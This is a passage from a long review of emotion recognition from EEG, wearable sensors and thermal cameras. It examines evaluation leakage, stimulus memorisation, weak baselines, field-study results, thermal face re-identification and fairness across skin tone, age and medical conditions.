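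Most reproduced results were moderately lower than the published ones. The comparison makes the field look better than it is, because it excluded methods whose results could not be reproduced to within 10%.

The larger fall in accuracy comes when methods are tested under common rules. Not all of this fall can be attributed to leakage, because the common rules also changed how the signals were processed and left less data for training. Each SEED session has only 15 clips, about three of which are used for testing, and results varied widely from person to person. BDDAE lost almost nothing under the common rules. MCAF had a higher published accuracy than BDDAE on SEED, but under the common rules MCAF scored 27 points lower than BDDAE.

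### Why testing on new people is not enough

A common remedy is to test only on people whose recordings were not used in training, so that the model cannot use anything it has learned about an individual. EEG contains a lot of information about individuals. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that correctly identified which of 40 people a recording came from 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

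The term "subject-independent" does not reliably indicate that a model was tested on new people. Li and colleagues use it for tests on new people, as most of the field now does, but Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues describe papers that use it when a single model learns from many people and is then tested on those same people. They list a study by Keelawat and colleagues in which accuracy on DEAP was 87% with everyone's data pooled and 69% on people left out of training.

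Li and colleagues argue that recognising a person helps a program less in predicting emotions than in predicting a diagnosis. Someone with Alzheimer's disease has the same label in every recording, whereas everyone in an emotion study goes through several emotions. This is mostly right, but people can still differ in their usual answers. If someone rated 30 of 40 videos as pleasant, a program that recognised that person and always answered "pleasant" would be right 75% of the time. Testing the program on people who weren't in its training data removes this advantage.

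A model can still recognise the clip. Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan each watch four clips. The researchers label clips 1 and 2 "happy" and clips 3 and 4 "sad", whatever the viewers feel. Each viewing gives five windows, so there are 80 in total.

Even if the signals contained no information about emotion, they would still carry traces of the person (such as the shape of the skull), the clip (such as its flashes and loud passages) and the moment of recording (such as the drift of an electrode). The table shows how well a model could do by memorising these traces alone.

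| What the researchers hold back for the test | Training windows | Test windows | What the model can use | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random window from each viewing | 64 | 16 | The moment and the clip | 100% |
| Ana's viewings of clips 1 and 3 | 70 | 10 | The clip, from the other three viewers | 100% |
| Everything from Ana | 60 | 20 | The clip, from the other three viewers | 100% |
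| Clips 1 and 3, for all viewers | 40 | 40 | Only the person, who has as many happy as sad labels | 50% |
| Ana's viewings of clips 1 and 3, with training only on the others' viewings of clips 2 and 4 | 30 | 10 | Nothing | 50% |

In the third row, the training data includes nothing from Ana, but it does include recordings of Ben, Chloe and Dan watching clip 1. The model has learned to link signals with that clip's flashes to the label "happy", so it can score 100% on this seemingly strict test of a new person without detecting any emotion. The last row excludes both the person and the clip from training, which leaves 40 of the 80 windows unused.

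If viewers labelled their own emotions, recognising the clip would help the model less. Suppose Ana and Ben felt happy during clip 1, while Chloe and Dan felt sad. Recognising clip 1 would then not help the model predict whether a viewer reported feeling happy or sad.

*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) tested whether published models use this shortcut. It ran three models, all designed to work on new people, on SEED and on FACED, a dataset of 123 people who watched 28 clips. In both datasets, the clip determines the label.

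They first checked whether the models' internal output contained information about which clip was playing. A simple classifier trained on that output identified the right clip on SEED 40% to 44% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. Information about the emotion alone could have given only 20% accuracy, because SEED has five clips for each emotion.

The researchers then measured how much accuracy depended on familiar clips. They retrained the final classifier of each model on a reduced set of clips and tested it on new people, once with clips from that set and once with other clips. Both tests used the same amount of training data, so a difference in accuracy between them could not come from having fewer examples. One model, DAEST, distinguished positive from negative emotions on FACED with 82% accuracy for familiar clips and 61% for new ones.

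Even the 61% was inflated. When Xu and Plataniotis shuffled the training labels, leaving nothing to learn, the same model still scored about 60% on new clips. The published code picks the best epoch by its score on the test data, which inflates the result more when the test set is small, as it was for new clips. After correcting for this, they put DAEST's drop in accuracy on new clips at 26 points. Across all three models and both datasets, the corrected drops ranged from 2 to 44 points. They consider these minimums because the main part of each model had already trained on every clip, and only the final classifier was trained without the test clips.

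The highest figure comes from the nine-emotion version of FACED, which has only about three clips per emotion. Holding back clips for the test left the model with fewer examples of the emotions it had to recognise, which may account for part of the fall in accuracy. When models had to distinguish two emotions on FACED or three on SEED, the losses were between 5 and 26 points. A model called MSHCL had the two smallest losses, 2 and 5 points, so not every model depends heavily on familiar clips.

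Xu and Plataniotis call the lost accuracy "memorization", but a model might instead learn a genuine reaction that occurs with only some clips. McVeigh and colleagues found that fear of heights and fear of spiders had different links to sweating, so a model trained on one might fail on the other without having memorised any flashes. The distinction matters to psychologists but not to someone thinking of buying the system, because accuracy on familiar clips does not show how the system will perform in situations that were not in its training data.

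Unlike in SEED, participants in DEAP chose their own labels. Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues' network did no better than chance on new people, even though they had watched the same videos as the people in the training data. One would expect this if familiar clips help mainly when they determine the label, although DEAP and SEED also differ in other ways.

### Do the same problems affect wristbands and thermal cameras?

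Any signal that changes slowly can reveal when it was recorded, so windows from a wristband or thermal camera can leak in the same way as EEG windows. Researchers have to measure how much this inflates accuracy for each kind of sensor.

*Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) is the closest thing to an audit of wearables. It reviews 22 studies that detected stress from skin conductance alone. Seven had the same people in the training and test data, but all seven date from 2022 or earlier, so practice has improved. Test data has continued to influence models in other ways. Liu and Ning count four studies with this problem, though they describe five. One of these reported 100% accuracy after using the labels of all its recordings, including the test ones, to prepare the signals.

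Dividing the data correctly does not always lower the score dramatically. One research group scored 0.92 on the F1 measure when it divided its skin conductance recordings at random. When the group later used the same data to test a newer type of model on people it had not been trained on, the model scored 0.85.

Overlapping windows can even lower a score when the test is sound. Liu and Ning describe a study on WESAD, the Bosch dataset, that tested its classifiers on people who were not in the training data. Starting a new window every 30 seconds instead of every quarter of a second raised every classifier's F1 score by more than 11 points. Overlapping windows are near-copies of each other, so they can inflate a score if they fall in both the training and test data, but mostly add repetition if they are all in the training data.

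Oliver and Dakshit (2025) found a much larger gap in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*. They trained a neural network on one-second windows from WESAD's chest sensors to distinguish a neutral state, stress and amusement. When tested on new people, it was right between 55% and 83% of the time, depending on the sensor. When the training and test data both included windows from every person, accuracy was above 99.7% for every sensor.

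The improvement for skin temperature, from 55% to 99.9%, is especially suspicious because Schmidt and colleagues had found temperature alone almost useless for detecting stress in the same experiment. Each person came for only one session, with stress and amusement in separate periods. If skin temperature drifted over the session, a reading could show when it was taken, and so which label it had. The motion sensors did almost as well as the others, which also suggests that the network had learned something besides the body's response to stress.

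Another result from the same study is hard to explain physiologically. A network trained on the heart's electrical activity also classified windows of skin temperature, with an F1 of 0.92. One second of heart recording usually contains a heartbeat, while one second of skin temperature is almost a flat line. Oliver and Dakshit see this as a sign that the signals are compatible under their procedure, but do not claim to have found a bodily pattern common to all of them. They also acknowledge that with a single session they cannot separate what the network learned about a person from what it learned about that day. A second session on another day would help.

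WESAD also has a version of the clip problem. Everyone took the same stress test, which included giving a speech, so a classifier that detects speaking rather than stress will still score highly on new people.

There appears to be no comparable audit for thermal cameras. One would be difficult to carry out, since Ordun and colleagues found few standard thermal datasets with emotion labels. Some thermal studies do test on new people, including the one by Tang and colleagues. *Physiological and Affective Computing through Thermal Imaging* (2019) describes another, which tested stress recognition from breathing on each person in turn after training on the others.

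A thermal video contains many frames a second, and two consecutive frames show the same face in the same position at nearly the same temperature. If a developer shuffled these frames before dividing them into training and test sets, a model could match each test frame to a neighbouring training frame without detecting any emotion. High scores on posed expressions may instead come from the shape of the mouth, but readers cannot tell which explanation applies if a paper does not say how the frames were divided.

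## How much do models predict when the test is fair or outside the laboratory?

To compare models fairly, teams must agree before building them to use the same recordings, predict the same thing and be scored the same way. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) ran a competition under these rules, described in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*. Eighteen teams applied, the organisers invited fifteen, and twelve finished. Their methods ranged from fairly simple decision-tree models to deep neural networks, and all the teams had to publish their code.

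### Twelve teams and one dataset

The teams used CASE, a dataset of 30 volunteers from a robotics institute in Germany. Each volunteer watched eight videos of two to three minutes, two each for fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. Throughout, they moved a joystick to rate how pleasant and how activated they felt, each on a nine-point scale. Sensors recorded heart activity, pulse, sweat, breathing, skin temperature and the activity of three muscles. The teams had to predict the joystick ratings from these signals.

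The score was the absolute error, which is the distance between the predicted and reported ratings, added up over the two scales. The organisers compared every model with a random baseline, which picks a rating at random, and a mean baseline, which always predicts the average rating in the training data.

These rules can give very different results. If a viewer's pleasantness ratings at four moments are 4, 5, 6 and 7, random guesses between 1 and 9 would be wrong by about 2.2 points on average. Answering 5.5 every time would be wrong by only 1 point on average. A model with an average error of 1.5 would therefore beat random guessing but do worse than answering 5.5 every time, which requires no sensors.

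All twelve teams beat the random baseline in all four kinds of test, by 0.48 to 1.90 points. They beat the mean baseline in only 22 of the 48 tests, or 46%.

| Training data | Test data | Teams that beat the mean baseline | Their lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths of the people | The other people, same videos | 7 of 12 | 0.008 to 0.50 |
| The beginning of each video | Later parts of the same videos, same people | 7 of 12 | 0.018 to 0.74 |
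| Videos for three emotions | Videos for the fourth emotion | 5 of 12 | 0.02 to 0.71 |
| One video for each emotion | The other video for each emotion | 3 of 12 | 0.23 to 0.52 |

A model that beats random guessing may have learned only which ratings are common. Beating the mean baseline is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the model learned from the body. In the test on new people, the model could have recognised the videos, the shortcut that inflates many EEG results. In the test on later parts of a video, it could have learned how a particular person was rating that video a minute earlier. Even a constant answer can beat the mean baseline, because the median gives the smallest average absolute error. Coles and colleagues mention stricter baselines, such as each person's own average rating.

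The last row of the table is the most relevant to a product, which has to deal with events its developers never recorded. Only three teams succeeded there. Five teams succeeded in the third row, which also involves new videos, but the baseline they had to beat was probably weaker, because the average rating for boredom, relaxation and amusement is a poor guess for fear.

Some of the winning margins are tiny. With tens of thousands of ratings from each person, a lead of 0.008 points can be statistically significant and still be useless.

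The organisers then replaced the body signals in the test data with random noise for three of the most promising models. Predictions got worse in all but one of the twelve comparisons, so these models did make some use of the signals. But real signals improved predictions by at most 0.33 points on a nine-point scale compared with noise. Even this may overstate how much the signals help, because a model trained on real heart data can make large errors when given noise, and may do worse than if it had been trained without heart data.

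The rules slightly favoured the teams, which could try their models up to three times on half of the test data before the final submission. But many teams said they would have liked more time, data or computing power, so the results are not the best that models could achieve.

These results also give psychologists reason to be cautious about using such tests to settle the dispute over bodily fingerprints. One team predicted feelings better in new people than at later moments, which might suggest that the link between body and feeling is much the same in everyone. Another team found the opposite using the same recordings.

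### Nineteen datasets under one procedure

A single dataset of 30 people might be unusually hard. The FEEL benchmark covers 19 sweat and pulse datasets, including CASE. Singh and colleagues tested 16 model architectures on each dataset, always on people who were not in the training data.

Across datasets, the best F1 score ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 for telling high from low arousal, and from 0.40 to 0.98 for telling positive from negative valence. When models had to distinguish all four combinations of arousal and valence, the best score was below 0.6 on 11 of the 19 datasets. Models that used simple summaries of the signals, such as the number of sweat responses, produced 107 of the 114 best results in the two-way tasks. Networks that worked on the raw signal rarely scored best, so a more elaborate network would not obviously improve the results.

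These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. In the formula for F1, precision is the share of detections that are right and recall is the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 75 of 100 segments are labelled "high arousal", a program that always answers "high" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86 without using any sensor data. Always answering "high" is therefore a baseline for F1, just as always predicting the mean is a baseline for absolute error.

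The table applies the rule to eight of the datasets, using the label counts that Singh and colleagues published.

| Dataset and activity | Share labelled high arousal | F1 of always answering "high" | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, the Bosch stress experiment | 50% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ScientISST MOVE, lifting, walking and running | 33% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| ForDigitStress, online job interviews | 86% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
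| CASE, films rated by joystick | 25% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Unobtrusive, office tasks | 77% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EmoWear, video clips | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| LAUREATE, university classes | 74% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Dapper, five days of ordinary life | 75% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Always answering "high" would beat the best model in nine of the 19 datasets. In six others, the best model would lead by about 0.03 or less. The remaining four show a clear lead, but models can score well on one of them, ScientISST MOVE, by detecting physical effort, and in another, WESAD, stress coincides with talking.

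This comparison assumes that F1 refers to the "high" label. Some researchers instead calculate F1 for each label and average the two. By that measure, always answering "high" would score only 0.43 on Dapper, and the best model's 0.81 would be a real success. Singh and colleagues do not state which version they used, but their results fit the first better. The best score is above 0.80 in all seven datasets where at least two thirds of the segments are labelled "high". Where fewer than 40% are, it is 0.56 or lower, except in ScientISST MOVE. The published counts also contain errors. In one dataset, every demanding memory task should count as both high arousal and negative valence, yet the table lists 352 high-arousal segments and 176 negative ones. The comparison is therefore rough, but it is reason enough not to read 0.81 as "81% right".

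The published scores also benefit from choosing the best of 16 models by test score, which a buyer could not do.

### Scaling by a person's own range

Singh and colleagues also rescaled each feature using the participant's own lowest and highest values:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Scaling each person's readings between their lowest and highest values removes much of the difference between people. A heart rate of 80 becomes 0.25 for someone whose rate went from 70 to 110 during the recording, and 0.67 for someone whose rate went from 70 to 85. The scaling doesn't give the model any labels, but it uses the lowest and highest values from the whole recording, including readings taken after the moment in question. In a session with a stress test, the highest heart rate often comes from the test.

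A wristband could scale its readings this way only after it had recorded its wearer in both calm and agitated moments, which might take days. If it used data from only one uneventful day, the formula would stretch small changes over the whole range from 0 to 1. A system that screens passers-by would never have such recordings.

A more realistic correction is to subtract a resting measurement taken beforehand, since a product could ask a new user to sit still for a few minutes.

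### Body signals compared with human observers

A baseline shows whether sensors predict better than always giving the same answer. A buyer might also want to know whether sensors add anything to observing people and asking them questions. Chatterjee, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses*, made that comparison with 51 pairs of acquainted people from the student community in Cincinnati.

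Each pair had four four-minute conversations in random order, about harmless subjects such as food and sports teams. In one they agreed enthusiastically, in another they agreed mildly, and in the other two they disagreed vehemently or mildly. Sensors recorded both people's heart activity, sweat, breathing and finger temperature, and the researchers subtracted each person's values during a silent rest period. A classifier trained on the other pairs then predicted which of the four conversations a recording came from.

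| Source of information | Correct out of four options |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Body signals | 51.5% |
| Human raters with video and sound | 69.6% |
| The pair's own questionnaire answers | 79.5% |
| Questionnaire answers and body signals | 82.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives 74.0% for the questionnaires instead of 79.5%, but the ranking stays the same. Adding body signals to the questionnaires improved the result by three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the signals seem to offer little beyond watching people or asking them how they feel.

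The 51.5% is probably too high. The researchers tried up to 27,000 combinations of algorithms and reported the best. They checked it against shuffled labels, but only after choosing the best one, so the check does not correct for having tried so many. Their other three approaches reached 41% to 42%. They also excluded five pairs who had not followed the instructions, mostly by failing to sound negative, and this makes the remaining conversations easier to tell apart. They call the study exploratory because they tested so many algorithms.

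The sensors were far worse than people at judging valence (whether a conversation was positive or negative) and about as good at judging arousal. The raters misjudged valence in only 3 of 204 cases, while the best classifier got it wrong in 67. For arousal, the published table of errors implies that the classifier was right 70% of the time and the raters at most 71%. Some of the classifier's accuracy on arousal may come from speech, since people who argue or agree loudly breathe differently, and the label describes how the pair had to talk rather than what they felt.

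Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that sensors might help more when one person hides a reaction, as a client might after losing trust in a therapist. That is reasonable to test, but this experiment did not do so because everyone in it acted openly.

### Smartwatches in daily life

Laboratory participants mostly sit still and react to one thing at a time. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which students at Dutch universities and colleges wore a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, their phones asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The analysis of stress covers 730 students.

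The watch updates its stress score, which runs from 0 to 100, every three minutes. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, the algorithm is proprietary and stops scoring when it detects physical activity. Siepe and colleagues averaged the score over the half hour around each question and compared it with the answer. In simplified form, their model was

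watch score = a + b × (stress now − own average stress) + effect of the time of day

When a student reported one point more stress than usual for them, the watch score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100 (the slope b). A student who went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, a rise of six points, would therefore score about 3 points higher on average. By comparison, the score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, regardless of how stressed the student felt.

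When students' reports were one standard deviation higher, the watch score was on average 0.026 standard deviations higher. With the time of day left out of the model, the reports explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch score. The researchers tried 15 combinations of time window and delay, and the link was weak in all of them.

Careless answers or badly worn watches cannot easily explain this, because the same students and watches produced stronger links for sleep and tiredness. The corresponding slope for sleep was 0.26, ten times as large. On mornings when students said they had slept better than usual, the watch had usually recorded a longer sleep. The slope for tiredness and Garmin's "body battery" score was 0.08, in the expected direction.

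One likely reason for the poor result on stress is that the watch responds to arousal of any kind. The 2026 review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes a study by Van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's score was linked to positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not to negative moods with high arousal. Siepe and colleagues cite another study in which the score rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects, which suggests that it can reflect physical strain without stress in the everyday sense.

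Garmin's stress score may also be flawed. More than half of all values fell between 0 and 25, the range Garmin classes as rest, with a suspicious break in the distribution at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If so, a better algorithm might predict stress more accurately with the same sensor, which would fit the earlier finding that plain heart rate predicted reported stress better than Garmin's score did.

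The students answered a single question about stress, which cannot cover everything people mean by the word. Their average answer was only 2.4, so the study contains few moments of severe stress. The project had also excluded people with moderate to severe depression. The link might be stronger among people under heavier pressure.

Other studies of daily life found a somewhat stronger link. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* summarises several in which heart rate variability fell when people reported more stress, though often only slightly. In one of them, Kim and colleagues used a chest strap, which times heartbeats more exactly than a watch. Lower variability predicted higher reported stress, and reported stress predicted a fall in variability within ten minutes. Physiologists expect this direction, so the watch results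 suggest that daily stress has a small effect on the heart compared with everything else that changes the score, rather than no effect.

### Models carried from the laboratory to the field

Singh and colleagues tested whether models trained in a laboratory still work outside it by training on one group of datasets and testing on another. For arousal, laboratory-trained models reached an F1 of at most 0.72 on the four real-life datasets. Models trained on semi-realistic tasks, such as job interviews and exercise, reached 0.73. About 73% of the real-life segments are labelled "high arousal", so always answering "high" would score about 0.84 if F1 refers to that label.

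The highest transfer score was 0.88 for valence, from a model trained on job interviews, exercise and everyday movements and tested on real-life data. The score may be high because most segments in the training data were negative, as were about nine in ten in Dapper, by far the largest of the real-life datasets. A model that leaned towards "negative" would do well without having learned much about the body, and it is hard to see how data from running and lifting chairs could teach it to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. This explanation remains a suspicion because some of the valence counts are unreliable.

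Models trained on some real-life datasets and tested on another scored at most 0.49 for arousal and 0.42 for valence, far worse than models trained on data from other settings. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of real-life data. But they tried only two kinds of model in these tests and more in the others, and reported only the best result for each test. The comparison is therefore uneven, and is not good evidence that developers should avoid data from the setting where a product will be used.

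Labels from daily life are also coarse. For Dapper, the researchers applied one rating to all signals recorded from two hours before a phone prompt to fifteen minutes after it. Someone may have a meeting, lunch and an argument in that time. A model might track the body's changes correctly and still fail to match the label, or match it by learning the person's general level of activity. Better labels could raise the scores, but people would have to answer many more questions.

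None of these tests used thermal cameras. The competition recorded skin temperature with a contact sensor, and FEEL covers only sweat and pulse. There is no comparable evidence on how well a thermal emotion model trained in a laboratory works in an office or a station.

### The case for tracking one person's arousal

Defenders of the technology can accept most of these results and still argue for a more modest use. They would say the tests are too demanding because they require one rule to work for everybody in any situation, often for valence as well as arousal. The task is easier for a system that tracks one person's arousal, is calibrated to that person's usual range and has data on their current activity.

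Parts of this argument have good support. Sweat and heart rate respond to arousal in many experiments, and in the Cincinnati conversations the body signals did about as well as human observers on arousal alone. People also differ, and a general model averages out those differences. In the data from Siepe and colleagues, the slope between reported stress and watch score varied so much between students that it would be negative for about a third of them, assuming the slopes follow a bell curve. A general model would mislead those students, but fitting a model to each person could at least show that the score is no use to them.

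Personal calibration has limits. For a student whose slope is about 3.1, two standard deviations above the average, going from no stress to extreme stress would raise the watch score by about 18 points. But the score varies so much for other reasons that, with typical variation, its correlation with reported stress would still be only about 0.17. Calibration can show how a person's signal usually relates to their feelings, but it cannot remove the effects of climbing stairs, drinking coffee or the time of day.

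Published results for personal models look far better than this. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a 2025 review, lists a study by Can and colleagues in which personal models detected stress with up to 94% accuracy from heart signals and 100% from EDA. But each of the 32 participants gave only three labels, for a lecture, an exam and a recovery period, in a session of up to two hours. A personal model therefore only had to tell three parts of one session apart, and a slow drift in the signal may have been enough to do so. In a convincing test, the model would be trained on several days and predict stress on a later one, with calm and stressful events at varying times.

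Knowing the context helps because it rules out other causes of a change in the readings. Suppose a nervous speaker rehearses the same talk in the same room on five evenings, wearing a sweat sensor each time. The heat, standing and talking are roughly constant, so a steady fall in her readings would suggest she is becoming less aroused, although part of the fall might come from needing less effort. The sensor does not have to distinguish fear from excitement, because she knows which one she felt. A system that labels a stranger's emotion has no earlier readings from that person to compare, no record of what they were doing five minutes ago, and usually no report of what they felt to check its output against.

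## Are these signals fairer or more private than ordinary video?

Face recognition from ordinary photographs lets an operator identify people without their knowledge, and some systems have made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. In a thermal image, the heat pattern of a face depends mainly on the blood vessels beneath the skin, not on the skin's colour or texture, and most thermal cameras show little fine detail. For these reasons, Ordun and colleagues called thermal imaging "semi-anonymous" in a 2020 review and hoped it would reduce racial, ethnic and possibly gender bias.

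They also warned that the anonymity might disappear if an operator combined emotion recognition with face recognition. They found no research on whether a thermal image hides a person's age, sex, ethnicity or race. They list the ability to expose wigs and masks as an advantage of thermal cameras, but this ability does not protect privacy.

### Recognising a person by heat

Blood vessels near the skin's surface appear as warm lines on a thermal image, in a pattern that differs from face to face. Ordun's team describes a 2007 method by Buddharaju and colleagues that uses this pattern. Software smooths the image while keeping sharp edges, picks out the narrow bright lines, and compares the points where they end or branch, much as a fingerprint system does.

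The match is imperfect because the camera records the heat pattern the vessels produce, not the vessels themselves. According to *Automated Thermal Face recognition based on Minutiae Extraction* (2013), anger and stress alter the image, and the number of matching points varies even between pictures of one person. So the changes used to detect emotion cause errors in thermal face recognition.

Recognising someone from their blood vessels also requires an earlier thermal image of them. Ordinary photographs are far easier to obtain, and *VTF900* (Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can match thermal faces to them. A neural network turns each thermal or ordinary image into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same person. To identify a thermal face, the software ranks the people in a photo database by how similar their lists are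 to the list for that face. The table gives the best result from seven networks, all tested on people they had not been trained on.

| Thermal image | Result | Among 100 people | Among 888 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | Right person ranked first | 58% | 27% |
| Facing the camera | Right person in the top ten | 98% | 73% |
| Head turned | Right person ranked first | 38% | 16% |
| Head turned | Right person in the top ten | 84% | 46% |
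| Guessing | Right person ranked first | 1% | 0.1% |

The fall from 58% to 27% partly supports the argument for anonymity, since a thermal image would rarely identify one person in a city. But an employer with 100 staff could nearly always narrow a face down to ten people, and might then be able to identify the person from a shift rota.

Some of the test's conditions made identification easier. Everyone was in the photo database, whereas a passer-by may not be. People sat about two metres from a camera with far more pixels than most thermal cameras have. Its sensor also picked up some reflected near-infrared light, although Abaare and colleagues say that heat dominates indoors. But an operator with more photographs of each person would do better. With an average of 115 photographs per person, taken from many angles, the best network ranked the right person first among 900 people for 19% of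 turned heads.

### Turning a heat image into a photograph

Another method converts the thermal image into an ordinary-looking photograph and runs a standard face recognition program on it. Developers train the image generator on pairs of thermal and ordinary images of the same face. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the thermal image, until a realistic face remains. *FreqID-Control* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate summary of the person's identity, computed from the thermal image, because a generated face can look convincing and still resemble the wrong person.

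The program then ranked the right person first about 97% of the time in two test sets, but these contained only 10 and 42 people, none of whom were in the training data. Under a stricter rule that accepts only one false match in a thousand, it recognised 64% of genuine matches in the larger set and about 1% in the smaller one. *MTVDiff* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 87% and 94% on the same two sets, but its generator also used depth maps and written descriptions that included demographic details, so the result doesn't show how well people can be identified from heat alone.

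Li and colleagues acknowledge that skin colour cannot be determined from a thermal image, so the generator produces a plausible one. This supports part of the original argument, but it also creates a new risk that a guard who sees a realistic face with an invented skin colour will look for the wrong person.

### Can software infer sex, age or ethnicity?

Neural networks can clearly recognise a person's sex from a thermal image of the face. Farooq, Javidnia and Corcoran (2020), in *Performance estimation of the state-of-the-art convolution neural networks*, trained ten networks on ordinary photographs of celebrities and then on thermal faces. On 90 thermal images from other collections, the best network was right 93% of the time. The error rates for the team's own network, which scored 91%, imply that about 55 of the 90 images showed one sex, so always guessing that sex would have scored about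 61%. Jalil, Elseidy and colleagues report 99% accuracy in *Modified CNN Model for Classifying Gender of Thermal Images Using Cloud Computing*.

The networks may use the shape of the face, its temperature, or both. Farooq and colleagues cite clinical measurements in which men's faces were warmer than women's. An emotion detector that relied on absolute temperature and was trained mostly on men could therefore mistake a woman's cooler face for a sign of arousal. This is plausible, but the sex classification results don't test it.

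The evidence on age and ethnicity is weaker. In *Fairness on Synthetic Visual and Thermal Mask Images* (2022), a small network chose the right class, apparently an individual person, for 86% of thermal face images and 83% of ordinary ones, compared with about 1% for guessing. The network's output formed clusters that matched people of a known age, sex and ethnicity, such as a 35-year-old Black man. These clusters don't show that software could infer a stranger's ethnicity from heat, because anyone who has identified a person can look up that person's ethnicity.

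The argument for anonymity requires keeping emotion recognition separate from identification, which is also difficult in practice. Several thermal datasets used to recognise expressions, including Iris, Tufts and USTC-NVIE, also appear in Abaare and colleagues' survey of face recognition datasets. Abuhussein and colleagues took their emotion images and identification images with the same camera and published them together.

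### Hiding the face at the sensor

Engineers can try to remove a person's identity before the camera stores an image. Ordun and colleagues describe three techniques tested by Pittaluga, Zivkovic and Koppal in 2016, some of which need new hardware or firmware:

- The camera converts temperatures to pixel values in a way that obscures the range of human skin.
- It adds noise while it forms the image.
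- It deliberately over- or underexposes chosen pixels.

Such protection can remove the signal that emotion recognition needs. If a camera gave every temperature between 28 and 38 °C the same value, a face would appear as a uniform patch, and the quarter-degree cooling of the nose would not show.

Adding noise is a less drastic option. If the camera added an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 °C to every pixel, averaging 100 pixels on the nose would reduce the error to 0.1 °C. A quarter-degree drop could then still be visible, although the fine vessel lines would be lost. But someone who averaged 100 frames of a motionless face would reduce the error in each pixel just as much and could recover the lines.

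A camera could also calculate the nose's temperature and delete the image at once. Nobody could identify the face later, but the operator would still receive a reading meant to reveal a feeling. If people cannot fake bodily responses, as Ordun's team argues, they cannot hide them either. A wristband has the same drawback, even though it records no face.

### Do the sensors work equally well for everyone?

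A signal that doesn't depend on skin colour can still mislead more often for some people than for others. Skin colour may also affect optical pulse sensors, because melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light they use. If this weakens the signal, the software could miscount heartbeats and report stress that isn't there.

*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* recruited 56 people, with seven to ten in each of six skin-tone categories. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but accuracy did vary with the device and the wearer's activity. This suggests that skin tone doesn't cause large errors in heart rate, though groups of this size could miss a modest difference. Heart rate variability also requires more exact timing than average heart rate.

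Sweat sensors have a different problem, which is that some people's skin conductance hardly responds. In *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation*, nine of 69 young adults were non-responders. *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression* used its own definition, people whose responses were too small to count in over half of the trials, and found that 19 of 41 patients and 31 of 44 healthy people met it. A detector could label such people "calm" whatever they felt.

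Published accuracies may not reveal this, since researchers often leave out people who don't respond. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* describes this exclusion as routine in research on how people learn to fear a signal. Suppose a stress detector is right 90% of the time for people who respond and 50% of the time for those who don't. If one person in ten doesn't respond, its overall accuracy is 86%, but a study that excluded them would report 90%.

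Groups also differ in how strongly they respond. Only 22 patients and 13 healthy people were left in the depression study, and the patients reacted more than the healthy people to negative pictures and less to coloured cues. American studies have measured lower average skin conductance in Black participants than in white ones. A fixed threshold could therefore miss stress more often in Black wearers than in white ones, although the average difference does not show how often that happens.

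The measured effect of age on sweating looks small. In *Demographic factors predict magnitude of conditioned fear* (2015), Rosenbaum, Bui and colleagues studied 222 people as they learned to expect something unpleasant. Age, gender and education together predicted a small but statistically significant part of the differences in their skin conductance responses.

Heart rate variability falls more clearly with age, so a detector that treats low variability as stress may wrongly flag older people more often. Suppose RMSSD, the variability measure introduced earlier, averages 45 milliseconds in calm young adults and 25 in calm older ones, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. An alarm that goes off below 25 milliseconds would wrongly flag about 9% of the young adults and 50% of the older ones. Comparing each person with their own resting level would remove this particular error.

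Medicines and illness can also change the signals. The false labels in the table are errors that the bodily effects could plausibly cause, not measured error rates.

| Condition or medicine | Effect on the body | Evidence for that effect | Possible false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | Slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up | Well established | "Calm" during real fear |
| Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | Makes the time between beats vary widely | Well established | "Relaxed", because high variability usually counts as calm |
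| Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulatory condition | Narrows vessels in the fingers, and sometimes the nose, in the cold | Well established | "Stressed" in a chilly room |
| Menopause | Hot flushes cause sweating and warm the face | Well established | "Stressed" or "angry" |
| Anxiety disorders | Lower average heart rate variability at rest | Measured, but with much overlap between people | "Stressed" all day |
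| Autism | May change bodily responses, including those to noise or light | Mixed | "Upset" by a colleague when the lighting is to blame |

A resting measurement would help someone whose heart rate variability is always low, but not someone on beta-blockers, because the medicine also limits the rise above the resting level.

### Who is missing from the samples

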